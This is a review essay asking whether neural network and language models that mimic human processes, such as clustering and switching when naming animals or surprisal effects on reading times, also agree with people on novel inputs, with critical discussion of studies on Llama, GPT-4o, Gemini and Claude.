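# Do models that resemble human cognition in process also agree with humans on novel inputs?

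## What it means to match human processes and to agree with humans

Cognitive scientists build computer models of how people remember, read, recognise objects and make choices, and many of them now use neural networks. They can judge a model by its answers alone or by how it reaches them. A model has *process resemblance* to people if it produces its responses in a similar way. The resemblance can show in the order and timing of responses, in errors and strategy, or in the computation inside the model. Researchers often hope that such a model will also respond as people do to inputs unlike those it learned from, but whether it does is an open question.

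In the semantic fluency task, a person names as many members of a category as possible in a fixed time. Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths report in *Human memory search as a random walk in a semantic network* that when Thomas Hills and colleagues gave 141 people three minutes to name animals, the average person named 36.8. People tend to name several related animals in a row (clustering), pause, and then move to another group (switching). Suppose two models each name about 37 animals. One lists pets, pauses, and then lists African animals. The other lists the same number of real animals in an order no person would produce. Both models are then given a category that is new to them, such as things that could keep the rain off a camera. Which model's list will be more like the lists people give?

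Most people would probably choose the clustering model. No study appears to have made that comparison across many models, so the evidence comes from related work on recall, reading, vision and human choice. Much of the difficulty is in specifying exactly what resembles what.

### Signatures, representations and mechanisms

Clustering is a *retrieval signature*, a measurable regularity in how a person or a model recalls items. Behavioural signatures like this, which also include response times and typical mistakes, are easy to collect but only loosely constrain the underlying mechanism. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates this with two clocks, where knowing that clock A is digital does not establish that clock B is too. The paper also discusses an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford, in which two students pass the same exam, one by understanding the material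 and the other by cheating. This example applies directly to novel inputs, since new questions would soon separate the two students.

*Representational similarity* is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of items as alike. To measure it, a researcher typically presents the same n items to both systems, calculates the distance between every pair of items in each system, and correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances. The model's distances come from its internal activations, and the human distances come from brain recordings or people's similarity judgments. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys a large family of such measures. Comparing 100 animals involves 4,950 pairs, so a high score is harder to reach by accident than clustering is, which makes it better evidence of a shared process.

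The score depends on the items tested, though. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that in ordinary photographs an object's shape and texture go together, so a network that relies on texture can look much like a person who relies on shape. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) borrows a distinction from neuroscience between what a component represents and what later stages use. Two systems could represent animals in the same way but use that representation differently, with one choosing the nearest neighbour and the other the most common word. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs, although they expect the two to influence each other during learning.

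A model and a person share a mechanism when they carry out the same steps on the same information. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this strong equivalence, which requires the same algorithm running on the same basic operations. Under weak equivalence, only inputs and outputs match. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) find Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing a brain with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They rename it hard equivalence and propose a coarser standard based on seven features of problem-solving, such as trial and revision. They are probably right that no transformer meets the hard standard. In practice, researchers can defend a narrower claim about part of a task, which they test by altering the component in question and checking whether behaviour changes as the theory requires.

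Mechanism ranks highest because only a claim about mechanism has direct consequences for untested inputs. A signature or a similarity score describes only the inputs used to measure it.

### Accuracy, brain data and agreement

*Agreement with humans* means giving the responses that people give, mistakes included. Suppose people recognise 70 of 100 blurred photographs. A model that recognises all 100 matches their successes and failures on only 70. A model that also scores 70 may succeed and fail on exactly the same photographs as people do, or its 30 failures may all fall on photographs that people get right, in which case the two coincide on just 40. (Error consistency is a measure that corrects for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce.)

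A model can match or exceed human accuracy and still process inputs differently from people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reviews a test that compared 52 networks with human observers on 17 sets of unusual images, using more than 85,000 human trials. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came near human accuracy, and two exceeded it overall. But none came close to people on images stripped of fine detail, which fits other evidence that networks and people use different image features. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that language models now predict the next word so much better than people do that they have become less useful as models of human prediction. It attributes this to the models' superior memory, both for training text and for the words just read.

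Predicting brain data is another separate outcome. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to human or animal vision, some neural and some behavioural. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, and some neural and behavioural scores correlated negatively. The top two models in the combined ranking were 71st and 75th on the neural measures. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that quite different vision models score effectively the same when compared with recordings from human visual cortex, so a high score does little to distinguish one model from another. The question about the two animal-naming models is about agreement, which neither accuracy nor a brain score measures.

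### What counts as a novel input

A novel, or *out-of-distribution*, input differs systematically from the inputs in a model's training or fitting data. This definition works well when researchers control those data. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers train a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes, and then put a typo into a chosen share of the words. The typos are new to the model by design, and the share of misspelt words determines how far the test inputs differ from the training data.

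Outsiders rarely know what data large commercial models were trained on. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks from before its release and much worse on later ones, a sign that the older test questions had leaked into its training. *OODBench* (2026) treats novelty as relative to the model, because it depends on what that model learned. This complicates comparisons across many models, because the same test can be new to one and familiar to another.

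No one can inspect the data a person has learned from. Ilievski and colleagues note that people who seem to generalise from a few examples are drawing on a lifetime of experience. To address this problem, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on distorted photographs and estimated how many images a child of each age had seen. The four- to six-year-olds already outperformed networks trained on the standard 1.3 million photographs. The youngest children should have done badly if people owed their robustness to long exposure, so mere exposure is an unlikely explanation, though the estimate of what a child has seen is necessarily rough.

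According to *How do we generalize?* (2021), people also struggle with stimuli from a new region unless they have an explicit rule to apply. They may well disagree with each other on such inputs, which leaves less human consensus for a model to match. The workable convention is to define novelty by the model's data and to state separately what the human participants have probably seen before.

### The argument for a link

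Here h(x) is a person's response to an input x, and m(x) is the model's. If the model and the person run the same procedure on the same stored knowledge, then m(x) = h(x) for every x the procedure can take, including inputs that are new to both. If responses vary from one occasion to the next, each response has the same probability for the model as for the person. These conditions are strict, because the knowledge must match as well as the procedure, and both the person and the model must still use that procedure when the input is strange.

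*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how networks change during training, offers a practical test. If researchers have found a real mechanism, their account should predict behaviour when inputs are changed in controlled ways that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Ilievski and colleagues argue from the opposite case that people and machines generalise differently because they use different processes and arrive at different products (concepts and rules for people, statistical patterns for machines).

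Some researchers expect language models to share mechanisms with people because they think that systems under pressure to solve the same problem converge. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on an article about language models and linguistics, defends that expectation by pointing to parallels between the structures linguists posit and those that emerge in networks. One commentator, Resnik, asks why anyone would expect the inner workings of language machines built by aliens to correspond to human ones. The reply attributes the disagreement partly to different levels of confidence in convergence. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) offers some support for convergence: vision models that classified images better also matched brain data better, with a correlation of 0.53 on the standard ImageNet test and 0.46 on a harder variant. These correlations are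 moderate and, given what Ahlert and colleagues found, are weak evidence about agreement in behaviour.

If the argument is right, then among models that do equally well on familiar inputs, those that process inputs more like people do should agree with people more on novel ones. The clustering model should therefore agree with people most, and damaging its human-like component should lower that agreement.

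### The argument against

Researchers have to infer a shared mechanism from patterns in behavior, and several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The best example comes from the semantic fluency task. Hills and colleagues found that people take longest over the first word of a new cluster and tend to leave a cluster when recall slows to about its long-run average, much as an animal should leave a depleted patch of food. Their model had two processes, a local search by similarity and a switch to a global cue (word frequency) when the local search yielded too few words.

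Abbott and colleagues then reproduced the pattern with a single process, a simulated random walk over a network of 5,018 words. The network linked each word to the words people gave when prompted with it. The walk had no rule for leaving a cluster and no information about where clusters lay. In *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, Jones, Hills and Todd objected that such a network already contains human retrieval, because its links record what people recalled, and that the walk had failed on a representation derived from text. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) responded with a random walk that succeeded on networks learned from text. In *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*, Moore (2025) sided with Hills after tests with modern embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers.

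The mechanism behind clustering in people is still disputed, and clustering alone does not show that a model shares it. The rival mechanisms might also make different predictions about the camera and the rain. A search that switches to frequency would return to common objects, while a random walk would continue from the last word. Language models pose the same problem. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that models using only the words before a gap can correlate with people's guesses at the missing word to a similar degree as models using the words on both sides.

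A genuine match may also cover too little of a process to ensure agreement on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then made simplified copies by compressing the numbers that determine which earlier symbols the network draws on. With as few as four dimensions left, a copy made nearly the same predictions as its original on familiar bracket patterns. On patterns absent from training, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Agreement should have been easier here than between a language model and a person, who share far less than each copy shared with its original.

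On this view, models that match people equally well on familiar inputs should vary in how well they match people on novel ones. A model's resemblance score should add little to predictions of that match based on its accuracy and training data.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on both predictions. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid ones. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring the brackets to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but the networks differed on strings for which the rules give different answers, such as ")(". Some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few relied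 only on the first symbol.

Some networks contained attention heads, components that weight earlier symbols, whose weights tracked violations of nesting on familiar strings. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Li and colleagues then made the attention weight all earlier symbols equally. In networks with one type of violation-tracking head, use of the nesting rule on new strings fell, as expected if the head implements the rule. In networks with another type, it rose, so those heads had worked against the rule even though their presence predicted its use.

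Resemblance to human processes could therefore predict agreement without causing it. That would be enough for choosing between two finished models, but it would be a poor reason to train a model to resemble humans in the hope that agreement will follow. Li and colleagues used no human data, and their networks were small and built in nearly the same way, so only a comparison with people can settle whether human-like clustering predicts agreement with humans.

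## Measuring clustering and switching in recall, and how language models compare

To test whether a language model clusters words as people do, researchers first need a way to score a list of words. Psychologists have often scored the semantic fluency task only by counting the words a person produces. In *Clustering and switching as two components of verbal fluency*, Troyer, Moscovitch and Winocur (1997) proposed scoring clustering and switching separately. Among the 54 older and 41 younger adults they tested, both scores correlated highly with the total number of words.

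The list dog, cat, hamster, shark, whale, cow, pig has seven words and therefore six transitions. If the categories are pets, water animals and farm animals, the list changes category twice, from hamster to shark and from whale to cow, so its switch ratio is 2/6, or 0.33.

Another category scheme can change that score even though the list is the same. If we divide the animals by zoological class, shark is the only fish among mammals. The ratio is still 0.33, but the second switch now falls between shark and whale. If we divide them by zoological family, every transition is a switch and the ratio is 1.

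Troyer and colleagues' scheme has 22 categories, such as African animals and beasts of burden, and an animal can belong to several. Researchers who use it count a switch only when two consecutive animals share no category, so overlapping categories lower the ratio. The scheme originally covered 155 animals. In *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (Hills, Jones and Todd, 2012), 141 students named 369 different animals, and the researchers classified the other 214 themselves from descriptions on Wikipedia.

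A computer can also find switches without any categories. Hills and colleagues estimated how similar two words are from the contexts in which they appear in text. In a sequence A, B, C, D, they counted a switch between B and C if B and C were less similar than A and B, and less similar than C and D. About 65% of the switches this rule found were also switches under the 22 categories. Under this rule, two transitions in a row can never both be switches, because each pair of words would have to be less similar than the other, so even a person who jumped to a new kind of animal with every word would score below 0.5.

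Neither hand-made categories nor word vectors are clearly the right way to identify switches. Zemla and Castro (2025) note in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data* that hand-made categories often agree better than word vectors with the switches people mark in their own lists. Vectors do badly on words with several meanings. People might well call a dove and a pigeon similar, but "dove" is also a soap brand and a past tense of "dive", which makes its vector less similar to that of "pigeon".

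*Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* uses a language model's attention patterns to divide each list into its own set of groups. The increase in people's pauses was up to 30% greater at the boundaries of these groups than at those of the fixed categories, which suggests that the new boundaries are closer to where people switched. But a researcher who chooses a grouping scheme because it fits the pauses can't then use the pauses as independent evidence for a theory of switching.

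### When to leave a cluster

Hills and colleagues wanted to explain when people switch. In their model, the probability that a person names an animal w next depends on s(w), its similarity to the last animal named, and f(w), how common its name is in Wikipedia:

P(w) = s(w)^a × f(w)^b / Σ [s(v)^a × f(v)^b]

The sum runs over every available animal v, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponents a and b set how much weight each cue gets, and the researchers fitted them to each person's list.

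Suppose the last word was hamster and only two animals remain. Mouse has a similarity to hamster of 0.6 and a relative frequency of 0.1, while horse has a similarity of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.3. With a = 2 and b = 1, mouse scores 0.6² × 0.1 = 0.036 and horse scores 0.2² × 0.3 = 0.012, so mouse comes next with probability 0.036/0.048 = 0.75. When the model switches, it uses frequency alone, so horse comes next with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. After horse, the model uses similarity again, and in a longer list other farm animals would become likely.

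The researchers compared versions of the model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves when a model gives high probability to the words people produced and worsens with each adjustable parameter. Frequency alone improved the median score by 75.5 over choosing at random, similarity alone by 70.1, and both cues used throughout by 98.6. Adding switches at category boundaries raised the improvement only to 100.1, while adding them at drops in similarity raised it to 104.8.

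So most of the improvement comes from having both cues, and little comes from switching between them. The researchers also took the positions of the switches from people's own lists, so the model did not have to predict them. The similarity-drop version fitted 131 of the 141 people better than the version without switches, but it had a built-in advantage because it ignored similarity at exactly the points where the next word was dissimilar.

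The pauses are better evidence. The marginal value theorem, from ecology, gives the best time for an animal to leave a patch of food. If the animal gathers an amount g(t) during t seconds in each patch and spends T seconds travelling between patches, its overall rate of return is R = g(t)/(t + T). R is highest if the animal leaves when its current rate in the patch, g′(t), has fallen to R. In the fluency task, words take the place of food. The average student named an animal about every 4.9 seconds, so a student who follows the rule should stop naming pets once the next one takes about that long to find.

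The students came close to this. For 132 of the 141, the pause before a cluster's last word did not differ significantly from their own average, and for the other nine it was shorter. After the slow first word of a new cluster, the second came much faster than average. Students whose timing departed further from the rule named fewer animals, about 5.4 fewer per second of departure. A non-significant difference is weaker evidence than a demonstrated match, since each student made only a limited number of switches. Still, the results fit the theory well, and at the time they looked like good evidence that people follow a rule for leaving a cluster.

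### The same pauses without a rule

*Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging* (Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, 2015) converts the steps of a random walk into pauses to compare the walk with people. The walk starts at the word "animal" and moves at each step to a randomly chosen associate of the current word. It adds an animal to the list only on the first visit, and the number of steps since the last new animal counts as the pause. If the walk visits dog, cat, dog and mouse, the list is dog, cat, mouse, with a pause of one step before cat and two before mouse.

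This explains how a walk can appear to deplete a cluster. When the walk first reaches the pets, nearly every pet is new, so the pauses are short. Later it keeps returning to pets it has already visited, so the pauses lengthen until it leaves the cluster by chance.

The researchers ran 141 walks of 2,000 steps in each of four versions of the model. The versions differed in whether the walk favoured stronger associations and whether it sometimes jumped back to "animal". In all four, the first word of a cluster took longer than average and the second took less time. In at least 138 of the 141 walks in each version, the pause before a switch did not differ significantly from the walk's own average. The relation with total recall also appeared, with fewer animals found in walks where that pause was further from the average.

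Abbott and colleagues then tested a minimal model that uses only the animals' categories. The next animal comes from the same category as the last with probability 1 − p and from another category with probability p. This model still produced the pattern. The pattern did not appear when the walk used the word similarities from the foraging study, probably because those similarities captured the animal categories only weakly. The pauses seem to require little more than a memory in which related animals lie close together.

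Jones and colleagues objected that word associations already contain human recall, and they took the objection to an extreme case in which a model that used fluency lists as its memory would reproduce fluency lists perfectly and explain nothing. *Predicting and Explaining Human Semantic Search in a Cognitive Model* (Miscevic, Nematzadeh and Stevenson, 2017) avoided this problem by building a network from speech addressed to young children. After 28,000 utterances the network contained 75 animal words, and a random walk on it reproduced the human pauses. The result depended on how similar two words had to be before the model linked them, and many other settings failed.

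The order in which people name animals can distinguish the two theories better than their pauses can. Avery and Jones (2018), in *Comparing models of semantic fluency*, gave both models the same word similarities, and both faintly reproduced the pause pattern. But the foraging model gave higher probability to the order in which people named animals, with a BIC of 357 against 421 for the random walk (lower is better). Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced graded similarities with links that were either present or absent, which gave a BIC of 432 for the foraging model and 435 for the random walk. The foraging model's advantage therefore depends on an assumption about how memory stores similarity.

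If foraging and a random walk would both almost certainly produce the pause pattern, seeing the pattern is not evidence for one over the other. The same is true when a language model shows the pattern.

### Predicting switches and producing lists

Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024) added a language model to the comparison in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*. They gave the 141 students' lists to Llama 2 Chat 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and measured how widely it spread its probability over possible next animals. The spread increased where people switched. The foraging model also identified the switches, as did a version of it that additionally used the usual order of categories. Earlier work had shown the same for the random walk, so success at predicting switches could not distinguish between the accounts.

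The researchers then had each model produce 1,000 lists. They scored the lists' overlap with the human ones using BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counting shared words and runs of two and three words. They also applied BLEU to the sequence of categories, using a revised scheme of 16 categories.

| Source of the lists | Overlap in animals | Overlap in categories | Transitions that are switches |
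|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk on word associations | 0.079 | 0.801 | 44.8% |
| Random walk on word-vector similarity | 0.075 | 0.658 | 40.8% |
| Similarity and Wikipedia frequency | 0.062 | 0.569 | 32.8% |
| Similarity and frequency in human lists | 0.122 | 0.783 | 49.8% |
| Similarity, frequency in human lists and category order | 0.182 | 0.851 | 21.4% |
| Llama 2 alone | 0.036 | 0.469 | 65.3% |
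| Llama 2 and frequency in human lists | 0.214 | 0.967 | 39.3% |
| People | 0.220 | 0.922 | 44.6% |

The random walk on word associations switched almost exactly as often as people did, and its clusters were almost the same length (2.16 words against 2.14). But its score for overlap with the animals people named was about a third of the score for human lists. The model with category order switched less than half as often as people, but its overlap score was more than twice the random walk's.

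If we rank the seven models by how close they come to the human switch rate, and again by their overlap with human responses in the animals category, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.04. This gives no sign that a matched switch rate goes with human-like responses, even in a familiar category. Heineman and colleagues did not make this calculation, and few datasets allow it, but seven models, several of them variants of one another, are too few to settle the question.

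A model can match the human switch ratio and still produce very different lists from people. A list of 37 animals with 16 switches has a ratio of 0.44, about the human rate, but there are some 7.3 billion ways to place those switches, even before choosing which animals to name. The ratio does exclude some models, such as one that names only pets.

The high overlap scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the frequencies that raised Llama 2 from 0.036 to 0.214 came from the same 141 lists that the researchers used for scoring. The model therefore had information about which animals these particular students tend to name. With frequencies from Wikipedia, as in the original design, the foraging model did slightly worse than a random walk on the same word vectors.

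The method of choosing words also mattered. Always taking the most probable next animal gave an overlap of 0.18 even with similarity as the only cue, compared with 0.08 for a random walk. The results support foraging over random search less strongly than Heineman and colleagues suggest. A model that always takes the most probable word produces the same list every time from the same starting point, whereas people's lists vary, and the overlap score does not penalise a model for lacking that variety.

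### How Llama 3's lists compare with people's

Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*. They started with 699 lists of animals that people had named in three minutes. They gave the first animal of each list to four sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and asked for more animals that come to mind. The prompt did not tell the models to imitate a person. After cutting the lists to 35 animals and discarding any list with an invalid name, the researchers had 681 human lists and 2,285 from the models.

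The probabilities that a list would move from each category to every other category, or stay in the same one, had a rank correlation of 0.70 between people and models. Some of this agreement is probably easy to achieve, because any source that tends to stay within a category will have high probabilities in the same places. Averages over hundreds of lists can also agree even when few of the models' individual lists look human.

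The models switched categories less often than people did, with a mean switch ratio of 0.40 against 0.55 for the human lists, so they named more items from a category before leaving it. Heineman and colleagues found the opposite for Llama 2, which switched on 65% of transitions when people switched on 45%. The two studies used different models, prompts, category schemes and ways of choosing the next word, any of which might explain the reversal. Their results don't support a general claim that language models switch too little or too much.

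Differences in scoring may account for much of the variation. The human switch ratio is 0.55 in one study and 0.45 in the other, even though the human data overlap. That 0.10 difference is two-thirds of the 0.15 gap that Lacosse and colleagues found between people and models. Their comparison is still fair because they scored both groups by the same rule, but the size of the gap could easily change under another rule.

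### Signs of switching inside the model

Lacosse and colleagues also looked for switching inside the largest Llama model as it processed the human lists. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity of an intermediate layer into word probabilities as though it were the final layer. At points where people stayed in a category, the later layers gave animals from that category an average probability of 0.0035 and other animals 0.0005. At points where people switched, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.0008 for animals from the category people were leaving and 0.0007 for other animals.

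The changes at the final output were small. At a switch, the probability of staying in the category fell by 0.16 standard deviations from one word to the next, and the probability of leaving rose by 0.14. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) also found that words at switches had lower probabilities than words within clusters in every model tested.

The researchers next tried to identify switches from the model's data. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen switch above a randomly chosen non-switch. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probability the model gave to the actual next word scored 0.751. That is respectable, but the method uses the word the person went on to say, and an unrelated animal will usually be less probable than a related one.

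A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, did much worse. On the real human lists, it reached 0.57 for the largest model and at most 0.60 for any model.

Lacosse and colleagues then replaced the next animal in each list with one that was either as similar as possible or as dissimilar as possible, and the probe's AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.98. They treat this as evidence that they had isolated a core mechanism of the task. A simpler explanation is that they had made the classification easy. A classifier could do very well on the altered lists using only the similarity between two animals, without any information about a decision to move on. Real switches are often smaller, as when a person goes from farm animals to pets.

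The weak result on real lists is therefore more relevant, and it gives little support to the idea that the model has a clear internal signal for switching where people switch. It does not rule out such a signal, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Lacosse and colleagues call their results preliminary. They did not alter the model's activations to see whether its switching changed, which would give evidence about the mechanism.

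### Three models at eight temperatures

A model might fail to match people only because its settings are wrong. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) tested this with three models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, in eight steps from 0 to 1 and compared the results with animal lists from 82 people.

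They did not score switches by category. Instead they converted the words into vectors and took three measures from each list:

- *Distance to next* is the average change in the vector for the whole list so far when the next animal joins it. Going from dog to shark should produce a bigger change than going from cat to dog.
- *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the sequence of large and small steps is.
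- *Distance to centroid* is how far the animals lie, on average, from the centre of the list, so it shows how widely the list ranges.

With all temperatures combined, people scored higher than every model on every measure. The models took smaller steps and covered a narrower range of animals, which fits the low switch ratio that Lacosse and colleagues found for Llama 3.

The models did match people on individual measures at some temperatures. Claude's steps were close to human size at 0.75 and 0.90, but its range matched only at 0.60. Gemini did best, matching people on both step size and range at 0.60 and 0.75. GPT-4o's range was too narrow at every temperature. Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting matched people on all three measures. Raising the temperature did not bring the models steadily closer to people, and choosing a temperature to fit one measure could worsen the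 fit on another.

To make the lists more varied, the researchers asked the model before each list to describe one of 30 occupations and then answer as a person with those characteristics. The human participants received no such instruction. A model answering as a farmer may name different animals from one answering without a role, so the results describe models answering in a role.

The researchers also drew the length of each model's list from the lengths of the human lists. This was sensible, because a new word probably changes the vector for a long list less than it changes the vector for a short one, and unequal lengths would have distorted the step sizes. As a result, the number of animals a model names cannot count as a finding. The models had no time limit and the researchers did not measure pauses, so the study has no model data to compare with the evidence that started the foraging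 debate.

Some of the matches may also be weaker than they look, because each model produced only about 30 lists at each temperature and a real difference from people could go undetected. The entropy result is harder to interpret. The measure, as the paper describes it, splits the steps in each list into large and small at that list's own median, so about half fall on each side. Ordinary entropy would therefore hardly vary between lists, and the differences may come from how the researchers adjusted for length. The findings on step size and range do not have this problem, but they depend on the vectors, which may not reflect how people relate animals to one another.

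### Networks, other categories and unfamiliar ones

Researchers can also compare lists by combining many of them into a network, with links between words that tend to occur close together. They can then measure how tightly neighbouring words interconnect and how easily one part of the network can be reached from another. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, applied network analysis to a related task in which the words must begin with a given letter. According to Paris-Colombo and colleagues, the networks from language models had weaker local clustering than human ones and were less well connected overall. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that related words in the models' semantic fluency networks were more dispersed and fell into more isolated groups.

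Based on that work, Paris-Colombo and colleagues expected the models to take larger steps than people, but they found the opposite. The results may not conflict, because a network summarises many lists at once, while step size describes the path through a single list. Each list could move in small steps, and the lists together could still produce a network of isolated groups if few of them crossed from one group to another. But one could defensibly describe language models as clustering either more or less than people, depending on the measure.

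Most of this research concerns animals, partly for convenience. Hills and colleagues collected lists in seven categories, including foods, cities and film titles, but analysed only the animal lists because they already had subcategories for animals. People may recall items from other categories differently. In *Semantic, Lexical, and Geographic Cues are used in Geographic Fluency*, Szary and Jones found that people naming items in a geographic category use geographic cues as well as the meanings and forms of words. A model that matched people on animals by following similarity in meaning might therefore do worse on places.

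Zemla and Castro offer some evidence on how well a fit to some people's recall carries over to other people. They used lists from 63 people in 27 categories, from birds to units of time. For each category, they reweighted the dimensions of a set of word vectors to better predict which word people named next. They then used the weights to guess the category of lists from people left out of the fitting. The best version was right 40.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance.

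That success implies that different relations guide recall in different categories, and the weights for most pairs of categories were indeed only weakly correlated. But the categories overlapped somewhat, since weights from any category tended to predict transitions better than the original vectors did.

The weights did not transfer to another task. Zemla and Castro used them to predict people's ratings of how similar two words are, in eight of the same categories. The original vectors generally predicted the ratings as well as the adjusted ones or better. The adjusted vectors did modestly better in a few categories, such as fruit, and much worse in others, such as vegetables. This result is only suggestive, because these are word vectors and not complete models of recall. But fitting the vectors more closely to human recall did not bring them closer to human judgments about the same kinds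 of familiar words, and novel inputs would presumably be a harder test.

None of these studies measures agreement with people on novel inputs. Naming animals is familiar to people, who learn animal names as small children, and almost certainly to language models, since lists of animals are common in their training text. Even the more unusual categories, such as units of time, are familiar to both.

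Answers in a category such as "things that could keep the rain off a camera" would be hard to score for clustering and switching, because the category has no established subcategories. A researcher could ask people to sort the answers into groups, or could look for drops in similarity between word vectors. Vectors would probably work poorly, because an umbrella and a plastic bag have little in common in ordinary text, but a person who needs to protect a camera might well name one right after the other.

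## Frequency effects and reading times, in ordinary and unusual sentences

Reading studies test this question more directly than recall studies, because researchers have compared the same language models with people on both ordinary text and sentences designed to mislead. These comparisons use *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with probability 1/1024 has 10.

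According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the time a word takes to process rises in proportion to its surprisal. If each bit of surprisal adds 2 milliseconds, a word with 7 more bits than another should take 14 milliseconds longer. The theory concerns the reader's own probabilities, but researchers can't measure very small ones by asking people to guess the next word, so they take them from language models. If the predictions fail, either the theory is wrong or the model's probabilities differ from people's.

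Long words and rare words take longer to read in almost any context, and they also tend to have high surprisal. Researchers therefore start with a baseline regression that predicts reading times from features such as length and frequency, then add surprisal. They usually measure the improvement in fit by the average gain in log-likelihood, which is higher when the observed times become more probable. Suppose a reader spends 260 ms on a word, the baseline predicts 230 ms and the regression with surprisal predicts 250 ms. If times scatter around both predictions with a standard deviation of 100 ms, the gain for that word is (30² − 10²)/(2 × 100²) = 0.04.

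The regression fits the number of milliseconds per bit to the data. A model can therefore score well if its surprisals rise and fall with reading times, even if the fitted rate would predict badly wrong times for another kind of sentence.

### Larger models fit ordinary text less well

Early comparisons suggested that models that predict the next word better also fit reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the reverse for 17 transformers from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The two datasets were self-paced reading times from 181 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper editorials. Within every family, the smallest model fitted best and each larger model fitted worse.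 The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

In *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) later compared 30 models of up to 70 billion parameters with the eye movements of 360 people. The smallest model, Pythia-70m, with 70 million parameters, fit best.

Rare words account for most of the decline in fit to human reading times as language models get larger. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) tested four model families on four sets of reading times and divided the words into five groups by frequency. In all four datasets, fit worsened most steeply with model size among the rarest fifth of words. The larger models gave these words much lower surprisals than the smaller models did, so the regressions underestimated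 their reading times.

Copies of the Pythia models saved during training show when the difference arises. For the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), models of every size learned at a similar rate and their fit to reading times improved. From step 2,000 the larger models became better at predicting rare words, and their fit then worsened faster. When Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose most in the larger models, which suggests that those models had been using clues from further back.

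One of the four texts was Agatha Christie's novel *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, which is out of copyright in the United States and easy to find online, so a large model may well have memorised parts of it. The participants were presumably reading most of it for the first time.

### Models that resemble word-pair counts fit best

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that ordinary reading times depend largely on very simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts a word from only the n − 1 words before it, so a bigram model uses just the previous word. Michaelov and Levy calculated n-gram probabilities from collections of up to trillions of tokens. Single-word frequency and bigram surprisal generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlations weakened as the n-grams got longer.

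They then took copies of three families of neural models saved at many points in training. For each copy, they calculated how well its surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals and with reading times. Within each family, copies that correlated better with bigram surprisals also tended to correlate better with the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. The correlation between the two measures was 0.97 to 0.99.

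That figure means that the copies most like a bigram model also fitted reading times best, not that bigrams predict reading times almost perfectly. Many of the copies came from the same training runs, so anything else that peaked at the same stage of training would show a similar correlation.

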